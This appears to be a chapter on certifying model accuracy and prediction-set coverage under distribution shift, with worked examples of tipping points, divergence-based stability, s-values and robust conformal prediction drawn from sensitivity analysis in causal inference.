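The two settings also differ in timing. In an observational study, the treated and untreated people all exist, and each either got the treatment or did not, but a deployment population may not exist yet when the developer issues the certificate. Nobody selected this year's test photographs from next year's, so the "chance of selection" is just a way of writing a likelihood ratio, not the probability of an actual event. The mathematics still holds if the analyst assumes a bound on the ratio directly. But future conditions can change the ratio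 after the certificate is issued, and a tipping point does not specify how long the assumed bound will hold.

Users and opponents may also adapt to the model. Applicants can learn which answers improve a credit score, and spammers can keep rewriting a message until a filter lets it through. Unlike a hidden gene, which does not react to the study it confounds, an opponent looks for inputs on which the model fails. Someone who finds one image that the classifier mislabels can send it a thousand times, and the error rate on that traffic will be 100%. Choosing a modest gamma means assuming that this will not happen, so a system with active opponents needs limits on what they can submit, or tests that search for such inputs.

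When a bound on confounding is turned into a bound on shift, the greatest loss is often the mechanism behind the bound. A bound on the odds of treatment concerns a decision somebody made, so people who know how such decisions happen can judge whether the bound is plausible. They can still do this for loans and medical tests. A credit officer, for example, can say what the bank saw but did not record. They can also do it to some extent for surveys, because people decide whether to respond.

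A hospital that buys a model developed elsewhere has much less basis for choosing gamma. Sahoo and colleagues cite a commercial sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals use. Its developer reported an AUC of 0.73, but researchers who tested it on one health system's patients found 0.63. Later work suggested that hospitals differed in their patients' other illnesses and in how sepsis appeared. No one had chosen the developer's patients from among that health system's, so a doctor would have no odds of selection to judge. A hospital in this position has to justify any particular gamma by how much hospitals have differed in the past.

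## Computing the tipping point of an error-rate guarantee

To find the tipping point, an analyst chooses a measure of shift, works out the worst error rate that each size of shift allows, and finds the size at which this rate reaches the limit. For a plain error rate, the last two steps need only a line or two of algebra. The result depends on the measure, and one system can tolerate more shift than another under one reasonable measure but less under a different one.

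### The worst-case curve

Suppose a distribution shift keeps every case's likelihood ratio between $1/\gamma$ and $\gamma$. This bound covers inputs and labels together, unlike the conditional bounds discussed earlier. Let $W(\gamma)$ be the highest error rate that such a shift can produce. The worst-case curve plots $W(\gamma)$ against $\gamma$. It starts at the test error, because $\gamma=1$ allows no shift. It never falls, because a larger $\gamma$ allows every distribution that a smaller one does.

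The tipping point $\gamma^*$ for a limit $t$ is where the curve crosses $t$. A certificate with a fixed radius $\gamma_0$ is the claim that $W(\gamma_0)\le t$. Since the curve never falls, that claim is true for every radius up to and including $\gamma^*$ and false for every larger radius. One tipping point therefore replaces all the fixed-radius certificates for the same limit. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the two approaches as one problem in which the objective and the constraint swap roles.

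For a classifier with test error $p$, the formula given earlier for a single input now applies to the error rate as a whole. Errors can grow to at most $\gamma p$, and the correct cases always keep at least $(1-p)/\gamma$ of the total:

$$W(\gamma)=\min\left(\gamma p,\;\; 1-\frac{1-p}{\gamma}\right).$$

The two terms are equal at $\gamma=(1-p)/p$, which is 19 for a 5% error rate, and below that the first is smaller. Setting the curve equal to the limit gives

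$$\gamma^*=\frac{t}{p}\quad\text{if } t\le 1-p,\qquad\text{and otherwise}\qquad \gamma^*=\frac{1-p}{1-t}.$$

The second formula matters only for poor models with high limits. A model with a 40% error rate and a limit of 70% has a tipping point of $0.6/0.3=2$, whereas dividing 70% by 40% would give 1.75.

Analysts can also invert certificates that measure shift in other ways. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) measures it by how far the data move. For any radius $\rho$, it bounds the worst-case loss by $c\rho+A$, where $c$ is a penalty per unit of movement and $A$ is the average loss minus penalty after each test case moves to wherever that difference is largest. Solving $c\rho+A=t$ gives $\rho=(t-A)/c$. This is a conservative estimate of the tipping point, which may be larger because the bound may exceed the true worst-case loss.

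A tipping point can also be measured in time instead of distance. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) defines a model's stability horizon as the longest time after training for which it keeps at least a chosen fraction, such as 90%, of the accuracy of an ideal reference model. Unlike a worst-case curve, the horizon requires labelled data from the later periods, so an analyst can compute it only after those periods have passed.

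### The classifier, and a robot that has never failed

For the running example, with its 5% test error and 10% limit, the observed tipping point is 2, as before. To allow for sampling error, the analyst replaces the observed 5% with its one-sided upper 95% limit. The usual normal approximation gives 5.36%, and the tipping point falls to about 1.87. (An exact binomial limit gives 1.86.)

| $\gamma$ | Worst error, from the observed 5% | Worst error, from the upper limit of 5.36% |
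|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| 1.5 | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 1.87 | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 15.0% | 16.1% |
| 5 | 25.0% | 26.8% |

Sampling error affects the curve only through $p$. If the true test error is below 5.36%, the true curve is no higher than the last column at any $\gamma$. The 95% confidence therefore applies to the whole curve at once, so a reader can choose $\gamma$ after seeing the table without weakening the guarantee.

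Now consider a warehouse robot that completes 3,000 test trials without a failure. Its buyer will accept a failure rate of 1%. The observed failure rate is zero, and multiplying zero by any $\gamma$ still gives zero, so the point estimate has no finite tipping point. Nobody should conclude that the robot tolerates every shift. The 3,000 trials only show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate under test conditions is below

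$$1-0.05^{1/3000}=0.0998\%,$$

and dividing 1% by this limit gives a tipping point of about 10.

For the classifier, sampling error reduces the tipping point by only 7%, and more testing could never raise it above 2 if the error rate stays at 5%. The robot's tipping point of 10 depends entirely on the amount of testing, and would be about 100 after 30,000 trials with no failures. With one failure in 3,000 trials, the tipping point would be 30 if calculated from the observed rate, but only about 6.3 if calculated from the upper limit.

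### Tipping points in divergence

A bound on the likelihood ratio has to cover the most extreme case. Many analysts instead measure shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio over the cases seen in deployment:

$$D(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{dQ}{dP}\right],$$

where $P$ is the test distribution and $Q$ the deployment distribution. It is 0 if the two are the same and infinite if $Q$ includes cases that are impossible under $P$.

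Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define the stability of a system as the smallest divergence that raises its average cost $R$ to a threshold $y$. They argue that engineers can more easily say how much money or accuracy they can tolerate losing than how large a divergence to expect, and they cite the debate over smoking and lung cancer as a precedent. This is a good reason to ask the user for a threshold instead of a radius, but the user must still judge whether the resulting divergence is large.

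Searching over all distributions sounds hopeless, but a classical result reduces the problem to a search over a single number $\lambda$:

$$I_y=\min_{Q:\;\mathbb{E}_Q[R]\ge y} D(Q\|P)=\max_{\lambda}\Big\{\lambda y-\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda R}\big]\Big\}.$$

The closest distribution that reaches the threshold gives each case a weight proportional to $e^{\lambda R}$ at the best $\lambda$. This weighting, called an exponential tilt, makes high-loss cases more common and low-loss cases rarer. To estimate the stability, the analyst replaces the average over $P$ with an average over the test data.

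For an error rate, $R$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the formula becomes

$$I_t=t\log\frac{t}{p}+(1-t)\log\frac{1-t}{1-p}.$$

For the classifier, with $p=5\%$ and $t=10\%$, this is 0.0207. The tilt doubles the weight of every error and multiplies the weight of every correct case by 0.947. The tilted distribution is also a worst-case distribution at $\gamma=2$, so here the same shift is a worst case on both scales, and only its measured size differs.

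One way to interpret the number 0.0207 comes from the theory of rare events, which is also the source of the formula. If nothing has shifted, the chance that a batch of $m$ cases shows an error rate of 10% or more is at most $e^{-0.0207m}$. That is about 13% for 100 cases and about one in a billion for 1,000. A shift at the tipping point could therefore be mistaken for bad luck in a batch of 100 photographs, but not in a batch of 1,000.

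A shift larger than the tipping point may do no harm. A customer with no night scenes has a divergence of 0.105 from the test data, five times the tipping point, but an error rate of only 2.2%. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on detecting shift in models for tabular data, also distinguishes the size of a shift from its effect on accuracy, and reports harmless shifts in income and hospital-readmission data. A tipping point marks where the guarantee can fail, so a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the divergence exceeds it will produce many false alarms.

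### High thresholds need more data

An error can cost at most 1, but other costs, such as waiting times or financial losses, may have no upper limit. Namkoong and colleagues show that their stability is then harder to estimate for high thresholds. They study costs whose tails resemble those of a gamma distribution, meaning that the chance of a very large cost falls off roughly exponentially. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the estimation error shrinks with the number of observations $n$ like

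$$n^{-\min\left(\frac12,\;\frac{\alpha}{\sigma y}\right)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the rate at which the tail falls off and $\alpha$, between one-half and 1, describes its shape.

For gamma-distributed costs, $\alpha/\sigma$ is the average cost, so the ordinary rate of $1/\sqrt n$ applies up to a threshold of twice the average. At four times the average, the rate is $n^{-1/4}$, and halving the error takes sixteen times as much data instead of four. The rate slows because the estimate depends on the average of $e^{\lambda R}$, which a few very large costs can dominate, and the sample may contain none of them. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no other estimator can do better across this class of distributions.

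Error rates avoid this slowdown because $e^{\lambda R}$ cannot become arbitrarily large. But when the data contain no failures, as with the robot, the estimated stability is infinite, and the analyst again needs the upper confidence limit. At that limit, 0.0998%, the stability is 0.014.

### When stability says more than the average

If several classifiers face the same limit and any shift is possible, the error-rate formula always ranks them by test error, so it cannot distinguish two equally accurate models even if one is more fragile. The measure becomes more informative when losses vary in size or when the analyst restricts which variables may shift.

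Namkoong and colleagues used a simulated queue to test the case of varying costs. One server handled three types of job, and each job's cost grew with the square of its time in the system. A neural network trained for this queue had the lowest average cost, 1,869. A simple rule that serves the job with the highest product of current cost rate and service rate averaged 1,904, and serving jobs in order of arrival averaged 2,337. With the threshold at about twice the network's average cost, the stability was 0.236 for the simple rule, 0.225 for the network and 0.108 for order of arrival.

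The simple rule's lead over the network was small at this threshold and grew at higher ones. The simple rule was also more robust than the network in five simulated shifts, including sudden surges in arrivals and gradually slowing service. The researchers chose these shifts but did not use them to compute the stability.

In their other experiment, they took the position of an analyst in 2015 who wants to use the US National Health Interview Survey to predict whether a person on a low income has visited a doctor's office in the past two weeks. They trained three models on 396 covariates. They allowed shifts only in a short list of core variables, such as education, employment, health status and home visits by health professionals, and kept the distribution of everything else given those variables fixed. This required another model to estimate each classifier's error rate at every combination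 of the core variables.

The threshold was an error rate of 44%, about three times the test error. The last column below shows the results of the error-rate formula for the same threshold and test errors, with no restriction on the shift.

| Model | Test error | Stability, core variables only | Stability, any shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 14.87% | 0.638 | 0.244 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 | 0.240 |
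| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 | 0.234 |

The three models are almost equal without the restriction, with the boosted trees slightly ahead, but the boosted trees come last once the restriction is applied. Survey data up to 2018 supported the ranking with the restriction, because the boosted trees became substantially less accurate while the other two models remained accurate. Namkoong and colleagues found that the boosted trees declined because they relied too heavily on home visits by health professionals, and the distribution of these visits changed a lot.

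The measure succeeded on a shift that nobody had designed, but this is a single case. The variable that caused the problem was on the list of core variables, and the measure might have missed it with a poorer list. Logistic regression and the random forest did about equally well in later years, despite stabilities of 0.965 and 0.709. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

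### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, use the same divergence for statistical findings in general. They ask how far the distribution must shift before a parameter $\theta$, such as a treatment effect, becomes zero and can change sign. Their measure is

$$s=\max_{Q:\;\theta(Q)=0} e^{-D(Q\|P)},$$

which runs from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough, so a high s-value is bad news. If the parameter is the mean of some variable $Z$, then $s$ is the smallest value of $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda Z}]$ over all $\lambda$, which a computer can find easily.

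An error-rate guarantee fits this definition if $Z$ is the error indicator minus the limit, because the mean of $Z$ is negative when the error rate is below the limit. The classifier's s-value is $e^{-0.0207}=0.980$, far above the 0.6 that Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest as a warning level. The exponent is minus the stability defined by Namkoong and colleagues, so the s-value and the stability express the same tipping point on different scales.

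The variable-specific version lets only the distribution of a chosen variable $E$ shift and keeps everything else fixed given $E$. To compute it, the analyst replaces $Z$ with its average at each value of $E$. For example, $E$ could be the time of day. The classifier's error rate is 30% at night and 2.2% by day, so the overall rate reaches 10% when the share of night photographs rises from 10% in the test data to 28%. This shift has a divergence of 0.128 and an s-value of 0.880. Its divergence is about six times that of the smallest shift of any kind that raises the error rate to 10%.

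An analyst can also use variable-specific values to decide what to measure in deployment. Gupta and Rothenhäusler examined a 722-participant randomized trial of an employment programme that raised earnings by an estimated 820 dollars. The estimate was most sensitive to shifts in age, education and earlier earnings. When they divided the data into two groups that differed in several characteristics, the estimated effects had opposite signs, at +1,637 and −848 dollars. They then estimated the effect in a target sample from a differently composed one, reweighting the data to match the target's averages for only age, education and earlier earnings. The error was smaller than without reweighting.

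### What a value of zero can hide

An s-value of 0 means that no reweighting of the data can remove the finding. Gupta and Rothenhäusler compute s-values for Anscombe's quartet, four sets of eleven points with the same fitted slope of 0.5 and the same p-value of 0.002. The first set scatters around a straight line and has an s-value of 0.465. The value drops to 0 if only the distribution of $x$ may shift, because a straight-line relation has the same slope wherever the points lie. The second set follows a curve that rises and then bends down, so moving weight along $x$ can flatten the fitted line. Its s-value is 0.63 whether the whole distribution may shift or only that of $x$.

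The fourth set has ten points at the same $x$ and one far to the right. That point is also higher than all the others, so the fitted line slopes upward under any reweighting of the data. The s-value is therefore 0, the best possible score, even though the slope depends on that single point. Reweighting cannot account for the different value a second observation at the far right might have had.

The paper also gives an s-value of 0 for the third set, a nearly perfect line with one outlier, but this appears to be a mistake. The outlier, at $x=13$, is well above its neighbour at $x=14$. Putting about 48% of the weight on each of these two points and spreading the rest evenly makes the fitted slope zero, so the s-value is at least 0.22. Gupta and Rothenhäusler warn that the search for a regression slope can get stuck at a local optimum, which may have happened here.

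For regressions with several coefficients, a shortcut is to keep all coefficients except the one being tested at their estimated values. This may underestimate the s-value but never overestimates it. A large result therefore shows that a finding is fragile, but a result near zero doesn't show that it is stable.

### Tolerance as the size of a group

A cap on the likelihood ratio is equivalent to a minimum subpopulation size. Restricting attention to a subpopulation that contains a share $k$ of all cases multiplies the frequency of each of its members by $1/k$, so the worst error rate in any subpopulation of at least that size is the worst error rate under a cap of $1/k$. For the classifier, a tipping point of 1.87 means that, with 95% confidence, no group containing at least 54% of cases has an error rate above 10%. The robot's tipping point of 10 means that no group containing at least 10%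 of cases has a failure rate above 1%.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, apply this idea to groups defined by any combination of chosen attributes, which may be continuous. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, also let the analyst hold the distribution of some variables fixed. They asked how accurate a model for diagnosing sepsis would be if doctors ordered laboratory tests differently for the same kinds of patient. They kept the distribution of demographics and disease fixed and computed the model's accuracy in the worst subpopulation of each size.

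At the hospital that supplied the data, doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital with similar patients, they ordered it for 23%. On the worst-case curve, the ordering rate reached 23% in the worst 39% of cases, which corresponds to a cap of about 2.6. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital roughly matched the worst-case accuracy at that point. The agreement is encouraging, but Subbaswamy and colleagues used the second hospital's ordering rate to find the point on the curve, so the prediction depended on data from that hospital.

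They also warn that estimates for very small subpopulations are noisy. A model that smooths over rare groups with high losses can make the worst case look better than it is. The curve is then too low and the tipping point too high, which overstates how robust the guarantee is.

### How the choice of scale can reverse a ranking

The classifier tolerates more than the robot on some of the scales used so far and less on others. All the figures below use the upper confidence limits.

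| | Classifier | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit of the test error | 5.36% | 0.0998% |
| Limit the user can accept | 10% | 1% |
| Tipping point in $\gamma$ | 1.87 | 10.0 |
| Tipping point in divergence | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Rise in the error rate at the tipping point | 4.6 points | 0.9 points |

On the gamma scale, the robot tolerates more than five times as much as the classifier. In divergence, it tolerates slightly less. The reason is that gamma measures only how many times more common failures may become, while divergence also depends on how common they were to begin with. If the tolerable ratio is $r=t/p$ and errors are rare, the divergence is approximately

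$$p\,(r\log r-r+1).$$

The bracket is about 14.1 for the robot and 0.30 for the classifier, so the robot's is 47 times as large. But the robot's failures are 54 times rarer, which more than cancels its advantage. (The approximation gives 0.014 and 0.016. The exact figure for the classifier is slightly higher because its errors are less rare.)

Each ranking is right for a different kind of shift. If the conditions that cause failures become three times as common, the robot's failure rate rises to at most 0.3%, well within its limit, but the classifier's error rate could reach 16%. If instead 2% of a new customer's cases are of a kind that hardly occurred in either test, and each system always fails on them, the robot's failure rate is at least 2%, twice its limit, while the classifier's error rate is at most about 7.3%. Comparing gammas therefore suits a buyer who worries that known causes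 of failure will become more common. A buyer who worries about a small share of cases on which a system nearly always fails is better served by divergence or, more simply, by the gap in percentage points between each system's error rate and its limit.

Rankings can also change when the analysis allows the inputs themselves to change. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) computes the smallest total penalty for reweighting cases and altering their inputs that raises the loss to a threshold. The analyst sets the penalty for each kind of change. If the penalty for altering inputs is infinite, the criterion reduces to the divergence measures above. If it is finite, even a system with no observed failures can have a finite tipping point, because some slightly altered input may make it fail. For an error rate, the calculation uses the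 distance from each test case to the nearest input that the model gets wrong.

Blanchet and colleagues compared neural networks trained in three ways on data about income, public health insurance and deaths from COVID-19. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs, gave the most stable networks when the criterion put a low penalty on altering inputs. Training that emphasizes the cases with the highest losses did better when the penalty on reweighting was low. Only the penalties differed between these comparisons; the threshold was the same. An analyst who uses this criterion therefore has to decide which kind of shift is more likely, and that decision can determine which model ranks as more stable.

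## Computing the tipping point of a prediction set

Some models give a set of answers for each case, such as "dog or wolf" for a photograph or "four to nine days" for a hospital stay. A certificate for such a model can guarantee coverage instead of a low error rate, meaning that the set contains the right answer in at least, say, 90% of cases. The earlier formulas still work once the sets are built, because a case counts as an error if its set omits the right answer. If the sets omit the right answer in 5% of test cases and the user can accept 10%, the tipping point is again a likelihood ratio of 2. An analyst can also choose a size of shift first and then build sets that keep the guaranteed coverage for shifts up to that size.

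### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed, builds such sets around any existing model. It uses a score that measures how badly an answer fits the model's prediction. If the answer is a number, the score can be its distance from the predicted value. If the answer is a label for a photograph, the score can be one minus the probability that the classifier gives that label. The method also requires a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used in training.

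Suppose the calibration set has 1,999 cases. The analyst scores the correct answer in each case and takes the 1,800th smallest score as the threshold. The prediction set for a new case contains every answer with a score no higher than the threshold.

This works if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the 2,000 cases is equally likely. The score of the new case's right answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 2,000, so its rank is 1,800 or less 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a poor model will produce large sets.

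Coverage can become arbitrarily poor if exchangeability fails (Memmesheimer, Heuveline and Hesser, 2025, *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation*). The 90% is an average over all kinds of cases. For example, a photograph classifier's prediction sets might cover 95% of daytime scenes and 45% of night scenes, which averages to 90% when one photograph in ten shows a night scene. For the customer with 30% night scenes, coverage would be only 80%.

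Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects for a known shift of this kind. It weights each calibration case in proportion to its likelihood ratio, so for this customer a night scene counts as 3 cases and a daytime scene as 0.78. The new case gets its own weight too, and its score is set to infinity because its real score is unknown. The threshold is the smallest score such that cases scoring at or below it make up at least 90% of the total weight. The analyst can compute this threshold only if the weights depend only on the inputs. If the right answers for given inputs have shifted too, the weights also depend on outcomes that nobody has seen.

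### When the weights are known only within bounds

Jin and colleagues extended the weighted method to this situation. They wanted to predict how an untreated person would have fared with the treatment. Only treated people reveal that outcome, so they supply the calibration cases, and a hidden confounder can make them differ from untreated people with the same covariates. The marginal sensitivity model limits the difference. If $p$ is the share of people who got the treatment and $e(x)$ is the propensity score, the likelihood ratio $w$ between untreated and treated people satisfies

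$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-e(x)}{e(x)}\cdot\frac{1}{\Lambda}\;\le\; w\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-e(x)}{e(x)}\cdot\Lambda .$$

If everyone has the same propensity score, the limits are just $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$.

The procedure works with any lower bound $\ell(x)$ and upper bound $u(x)$ on the likelihood ratio, so it also applies to a shift between test data and deployment. It has four steps.

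1. Split the labelled data, and use one part to train the model and, if necessary, to estimate the bounds.
2. Compute the scores of the $n$ cases in the other part and sort them from smallest to largest.
3. For each $k$, give the $k$ smallest scores their lower bounds as weights and give all the others, including the new case, their upper bounds. The share of the weight held by the $k$ smallest scores is
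$$F(k)=\frac{\ell_1+\dots+\ell_k}{\ell_1+\dots+\ell_k+u_{k+1}+\dots+u_n+u_{n+1}}.$$
4. Take as the threshold the $k$th smallest score for the smallest $k$ at which $F(k)$ reaches 90%.

Step 3 uses the least favourable weights, which make the covered cases as rare and the missed cases as common as the bounds allow. If no $k$ reaches 90%, the prediction set must include every possible answer.

### An example at gamma 2

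Let the likelihood ratio be between 1/2 and 2 for every case. The condition for 90% coverage is

$$\frac{k/2}{k/2+2(n+1-k)}\ge 0.9\quad\Longrightarrow\quad k\ge\frac{36}{37}\,(n+1),$$

so the analyst needs the 97.3% quantile of the scores. With 1,999 calibration cases, this is the 1,946th smallest score instead of the 1,800th.

Jin and colleagues call this the marginal procedure because its 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. An unlucky calibration set could give lower coverage. Their other procedure, which they call PAC (for "probably approximately correct"), promises that with a chosen probability, such as 95%, the calibration set at hand gives at least 90% coverage. When the bounds are constant, the PAC procedure computes the worst possible coverage as

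$$\max\big(\ell\times\text{share covered},\;\; 1-u\times\text{share missed}\big).$$

If the sets cover 95% of cases without a shift, this equals $1-2\times0.05=0.90$. The PAC procedure therefore needs only the 95% quantile, before any allowance for sampling error.

The gap between 97.3% and 95% arises because the marginal procedure uses impossible weights, not because the guarantees differ. A likelihood ratio must average 1 over the test distribution, but if 97.3% of cases had a ratio of 1/2 and the rest had a ratio of 2, the average would be 0.54. Dividing by the total weight hides this problem, and each missed case counts four times as much as a covered one. The PAC formula uses the fact that the ratio averages 1. Dorn and Guo removed weights of the same kind from the bounds on average effects.

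With constant bounds, an analyst can also get the marginal guarantee from the 95% quantile. Without a shift, a threshold at the 1,900th smallest of 1,999 scores fails to cover a new case at most 5% of the time, and the shift can at most double that rate. The marginal procedure is still useful when the analyst knows the bounds only up to a common factor, because its division cancels that factor.

The table shows the quantile needed for 90% coverage under each approach. The extra width assumes that the model's errors follow a normal distribution.

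| $\gamma$ | Quantile, marginal procedure | Extra width | Quantile, if ratios average 1 | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 95.3% | 21% | 93.3% | 11% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 34% | 95.0% | 19% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 52% | 96.7% | 29% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 73% | 98.0% | 41% |

The looser calculation also understates the tipping point. For a threshold at the 95% quantile, the marginal procedure certifies 90% coverage only up to a gamma of 1.45, although the true tipping point is 2.

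The PAC procedure loses much of its advantage once it allows for sampling error. Jin and colleagues give Hoeffding's inequality as one option, which here subtracts 0.061 from the estimated coverage for 1,999 cases and 95% confidence. The analyst then needs the 98.0% quantile, which is stricter than the marginal procedure's 97.3%. When the bounds are constant, an exact binomial limit is less strict and requires about the 95.9% quantile. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues used a tighter inequality than Hoeffding's.

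### When the bounds are wrong

The coverage theorem for the marginal procedure states that coverage is at least $1-\alpha-\Delta$, where $1-\alpha$ is the target and $\Delta$ is an error term. If the bounds hold for every case, $\Delta$ is zero. In its simplest form, it is

$$\Delta=\max\frac{1}{\hat\ell}\;\times\;\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\ell-w)_+\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(w-\hat u)_+\big]+\tfrac1n\,\mathbb{E}\big[w\,(w-\hat u)_+\big]\Big).$$

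The hats mark estimated bounds, and the averages are over the distribution of the calibration data. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so the term grows only when an estimated lower bound is above the true ratio or an estimated upper bound is below it.

In an observational study, the bounds depend on a propensity score that the analyst usually has to estimate. An inaccurate estimate does not weaken the guarantee if the true ratio stays between the bounds. Jin and colleagues found in simulations that $\Delta$ was often very close to zero even when the bounds were far off. But their simulations used confounding of a known maximum strength, and an analyst cannot use the theorem to check whether the chosen gamma is large enough.

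If the assumed bounds are too narrow for only a few cases, the theorem still limits the loss of coverage. Suppose the analyst uses bounds of 1/2 and 2, but 1% of cases have a true ratio of 5. The average excess is $0.01\times3=0.03$, so $\Delta$ is about 0.06 and coverage is at least 84% instead of 90%. For the PAC procedure, the error term is 0.03, which leaves 87%.

### The gamma-value

Jin and colleagues use these sets to compute a tolerance number for each person in a study. This number, the gamma-value, is the smallest confounding strength at which the prediction interval for that person's treatment effect includes zero.

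Suppose a student went through a teaching programme and got a grade of 3.4. Her grade without the programme is unknown, but the analyst can predict it from the other students. Say the 90% upper limit for that grade is 3.1 at a marginal gamma of 1, 3.3 at 1.5 and 3.5 at 2. The lower limit for her benefit is then 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, so her gamma-value is between 1.5 and 2. For a new student with neither grade on record, the analyst has to predict both. A simple method is to build a 95% interval for each grade and combine them, but the combined interval is wider.

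Unlike the tipping point of an average effect, a gamma-value depends on one person's outcome, which is partly random, so it need not converge to a fixed value as the study grows.

In simulations, Jin and colleagues let a hidden variable determine both the treatment and how much each person's outcome varied. Intervals that ignored confounding covered too few outcomes, while the robust intervals reached their target coverage in every setting, with sample sizes from 500 to 5,000 and gammas from 1 to 5. In another simulation, with a true confounding strength of 1.6 and relatively large treatment effects, about 10% of people had gamma-values above 2.5 and about 5% had values above 5. When the treatment had no effect, about 90% of gamma-values were below the true confounding strength, as the theory predicts.

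They then analysed student data from a research data challenge, in which the treatment was a programme meant to change students' beliefs about learning. With one-sided 90% intervals, 20% of the treated students had gamma-values above 1.05, 7.2% above 2, and some had values as high as 5. Over ten random splits of the data, the average share above 2 was 6.8% with the marginal procedure and 9.7% with the PAC procedure. There was much less evidence of harm, since only 3.6% of treated students had intervals entirely below zero even assuming no confounding.

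If the programme had no effect and there was no confounding, about 9% of students would still have gamma-values above 1.05 by chance, and about 3% would have values above 2, assuming that propensity scores vary little. The observed shares are more than twice as high, so chance alone is a poor explanation, but benefits from the programme, confounding, or both could explain them.

The largest gamma-values also depend on the size of the calibration set. With 1,999 cases of equal weight, the marginal procedure gives an infinite interval once gamma exceeds 14.9, so no student could have a higher gamma-value, however much the programme helped. In the PAC analysis, some students had values as high as 25. Jin and colleagues explain that the interval for the most extreme individuals includes zero only when it becomes infinite.

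### Choosing gamma after seeing the result

Jin and colleagues show that a reader can check a student's intervals at many values of $\Lambda$ without correcting for multiple testing. For each $\Lambda$, the hypothesis is that the student did not benefit and that the confounding strength is at most $\Lambda$. The analysis rejects this hypothesis when the interval lies entirely above zero. The conclusion is then that the student benefited or that the confounding is stronger than $\Lambda$.

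Let $\Lambda^*$ be the true confounding strength. A rejection is wrong only if the student did not benefit and $\Lambda$ is at least $\Lambda^*$. The interval at any smaller gamma lies inside the one at $\Lambda$, so if the interval at $\Lambda$ excludes zero, the one at $\Lambda^*$ does too. A wrong rejection therefore requires a mistake at $\Lambda^*$, which has at most a 10% chance of happening. A reader who believes that confounding is no stronger than 1.7 can use that value even if the report never mentions it.

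This guarantee applies to one student chosen without regard to the results, but not to the students with the highest gamma-values. If the programme helped none of 1,000 students and there was no confounding, about 100 would still have gamma-values above 1, and a reader who concluded that the programme had helped those 100 would be wrong about all of them.

The same problem affects the 7.2% of students with gamma-values above 2. If the confounding strength is 2, the guarantee allows up to 10% of all treated students to have such values without having benefited, so it is consistent with none of the 7.2% having benefited. In the simulations with varying effects, everyone the method selected had benefited, but this might not hold for other data. Jin and colleagues leave inference about selected groups to a companion paper.

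*Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) also inverts a series of tests, but its conclusions concern a whole sample. Assuming the average effect is zero, it gives lower bounds for the quantiles of confounding strength, such as the strength that the most confounded tenth of people must exceed. All the bounds hold simultaneously, so a reader can choose among them after seeing the results. A critic who attributes the result to confounding then has to explain how confounding could be strong enough for many people, not just one.

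A gamma-value does not estimate the strength of confounding, but it is a lower confidence bound on that strength if the treatment certainly did not help. Jin and colleagues suggest that a small experiment might help calibrate gamma. However, *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) proves that, for a general class of sensitivity models, no non-trivial upper confidence bound on the strength is possible, so the data can only bound it from below.

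### Separating input shift from outcome shift

To avoid needlessly large prediction sets, Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, bound an average instead of the largest likelihood ratio. They apply this bound only to the shift in outcomes given the inputs, which cannot be estimated from unlabelled data. They assume that, at every value of the inputs, the divergence between the deployment and calibration distributions of the outcome is at most $\rho$. To estimate the shift in the inputs themselves, they train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs, and weight the calibration cases accordingly.

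A set that covers a share $\beta$ of the reweighted calibration cases may then cover only a smaller share $z$ in deployment. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the stability formula for error rates gives the worst case, with $1-\beta$ as the test error and $1-z$ as the error limit. Coverage can fall from 95% to 90% at a divergence of 0.0207, which is also the classifier's tipping point. If the analyst fixes $\rho$ at 0.01, the sets must cover 93.7% of the reweighted cases to guarantee 90% coverage in deployment.

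Ai and Ren compared their method with one that bounds the joint shift in inputs and outcomes. They simulated data with 50 covariates, a true outcome shift of 0.01 and three sizes of input shift. Methods that ignored the outcome shift fell short of 90% coverage. Their method came very close to 90% with $\rho$ set to 0.01, while the joint method often returned infinite intervals.

This happens because the joint method treats a shift that the analyst could have measured as if all of it might fall on the worst cases. The largest input shift has a divergence of 0.64, and the joint method must allow for a total of 0.65. The formula then requires the 99.994% quantile of the scores, and with 1,000 calibration cases, even the largest score is not high enough.

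The saving depends on a good estimate of the input shift, and errors in that estimate can reduce coverage. The shift is hard to estimate with many covariates, so Ai and Ren offer a version that also estimates how the scores depend on the inputs. Apart from sampling error, this version's loss of coverage depends on the product of the two estimation errors, so it is small if either estimate is accurate.

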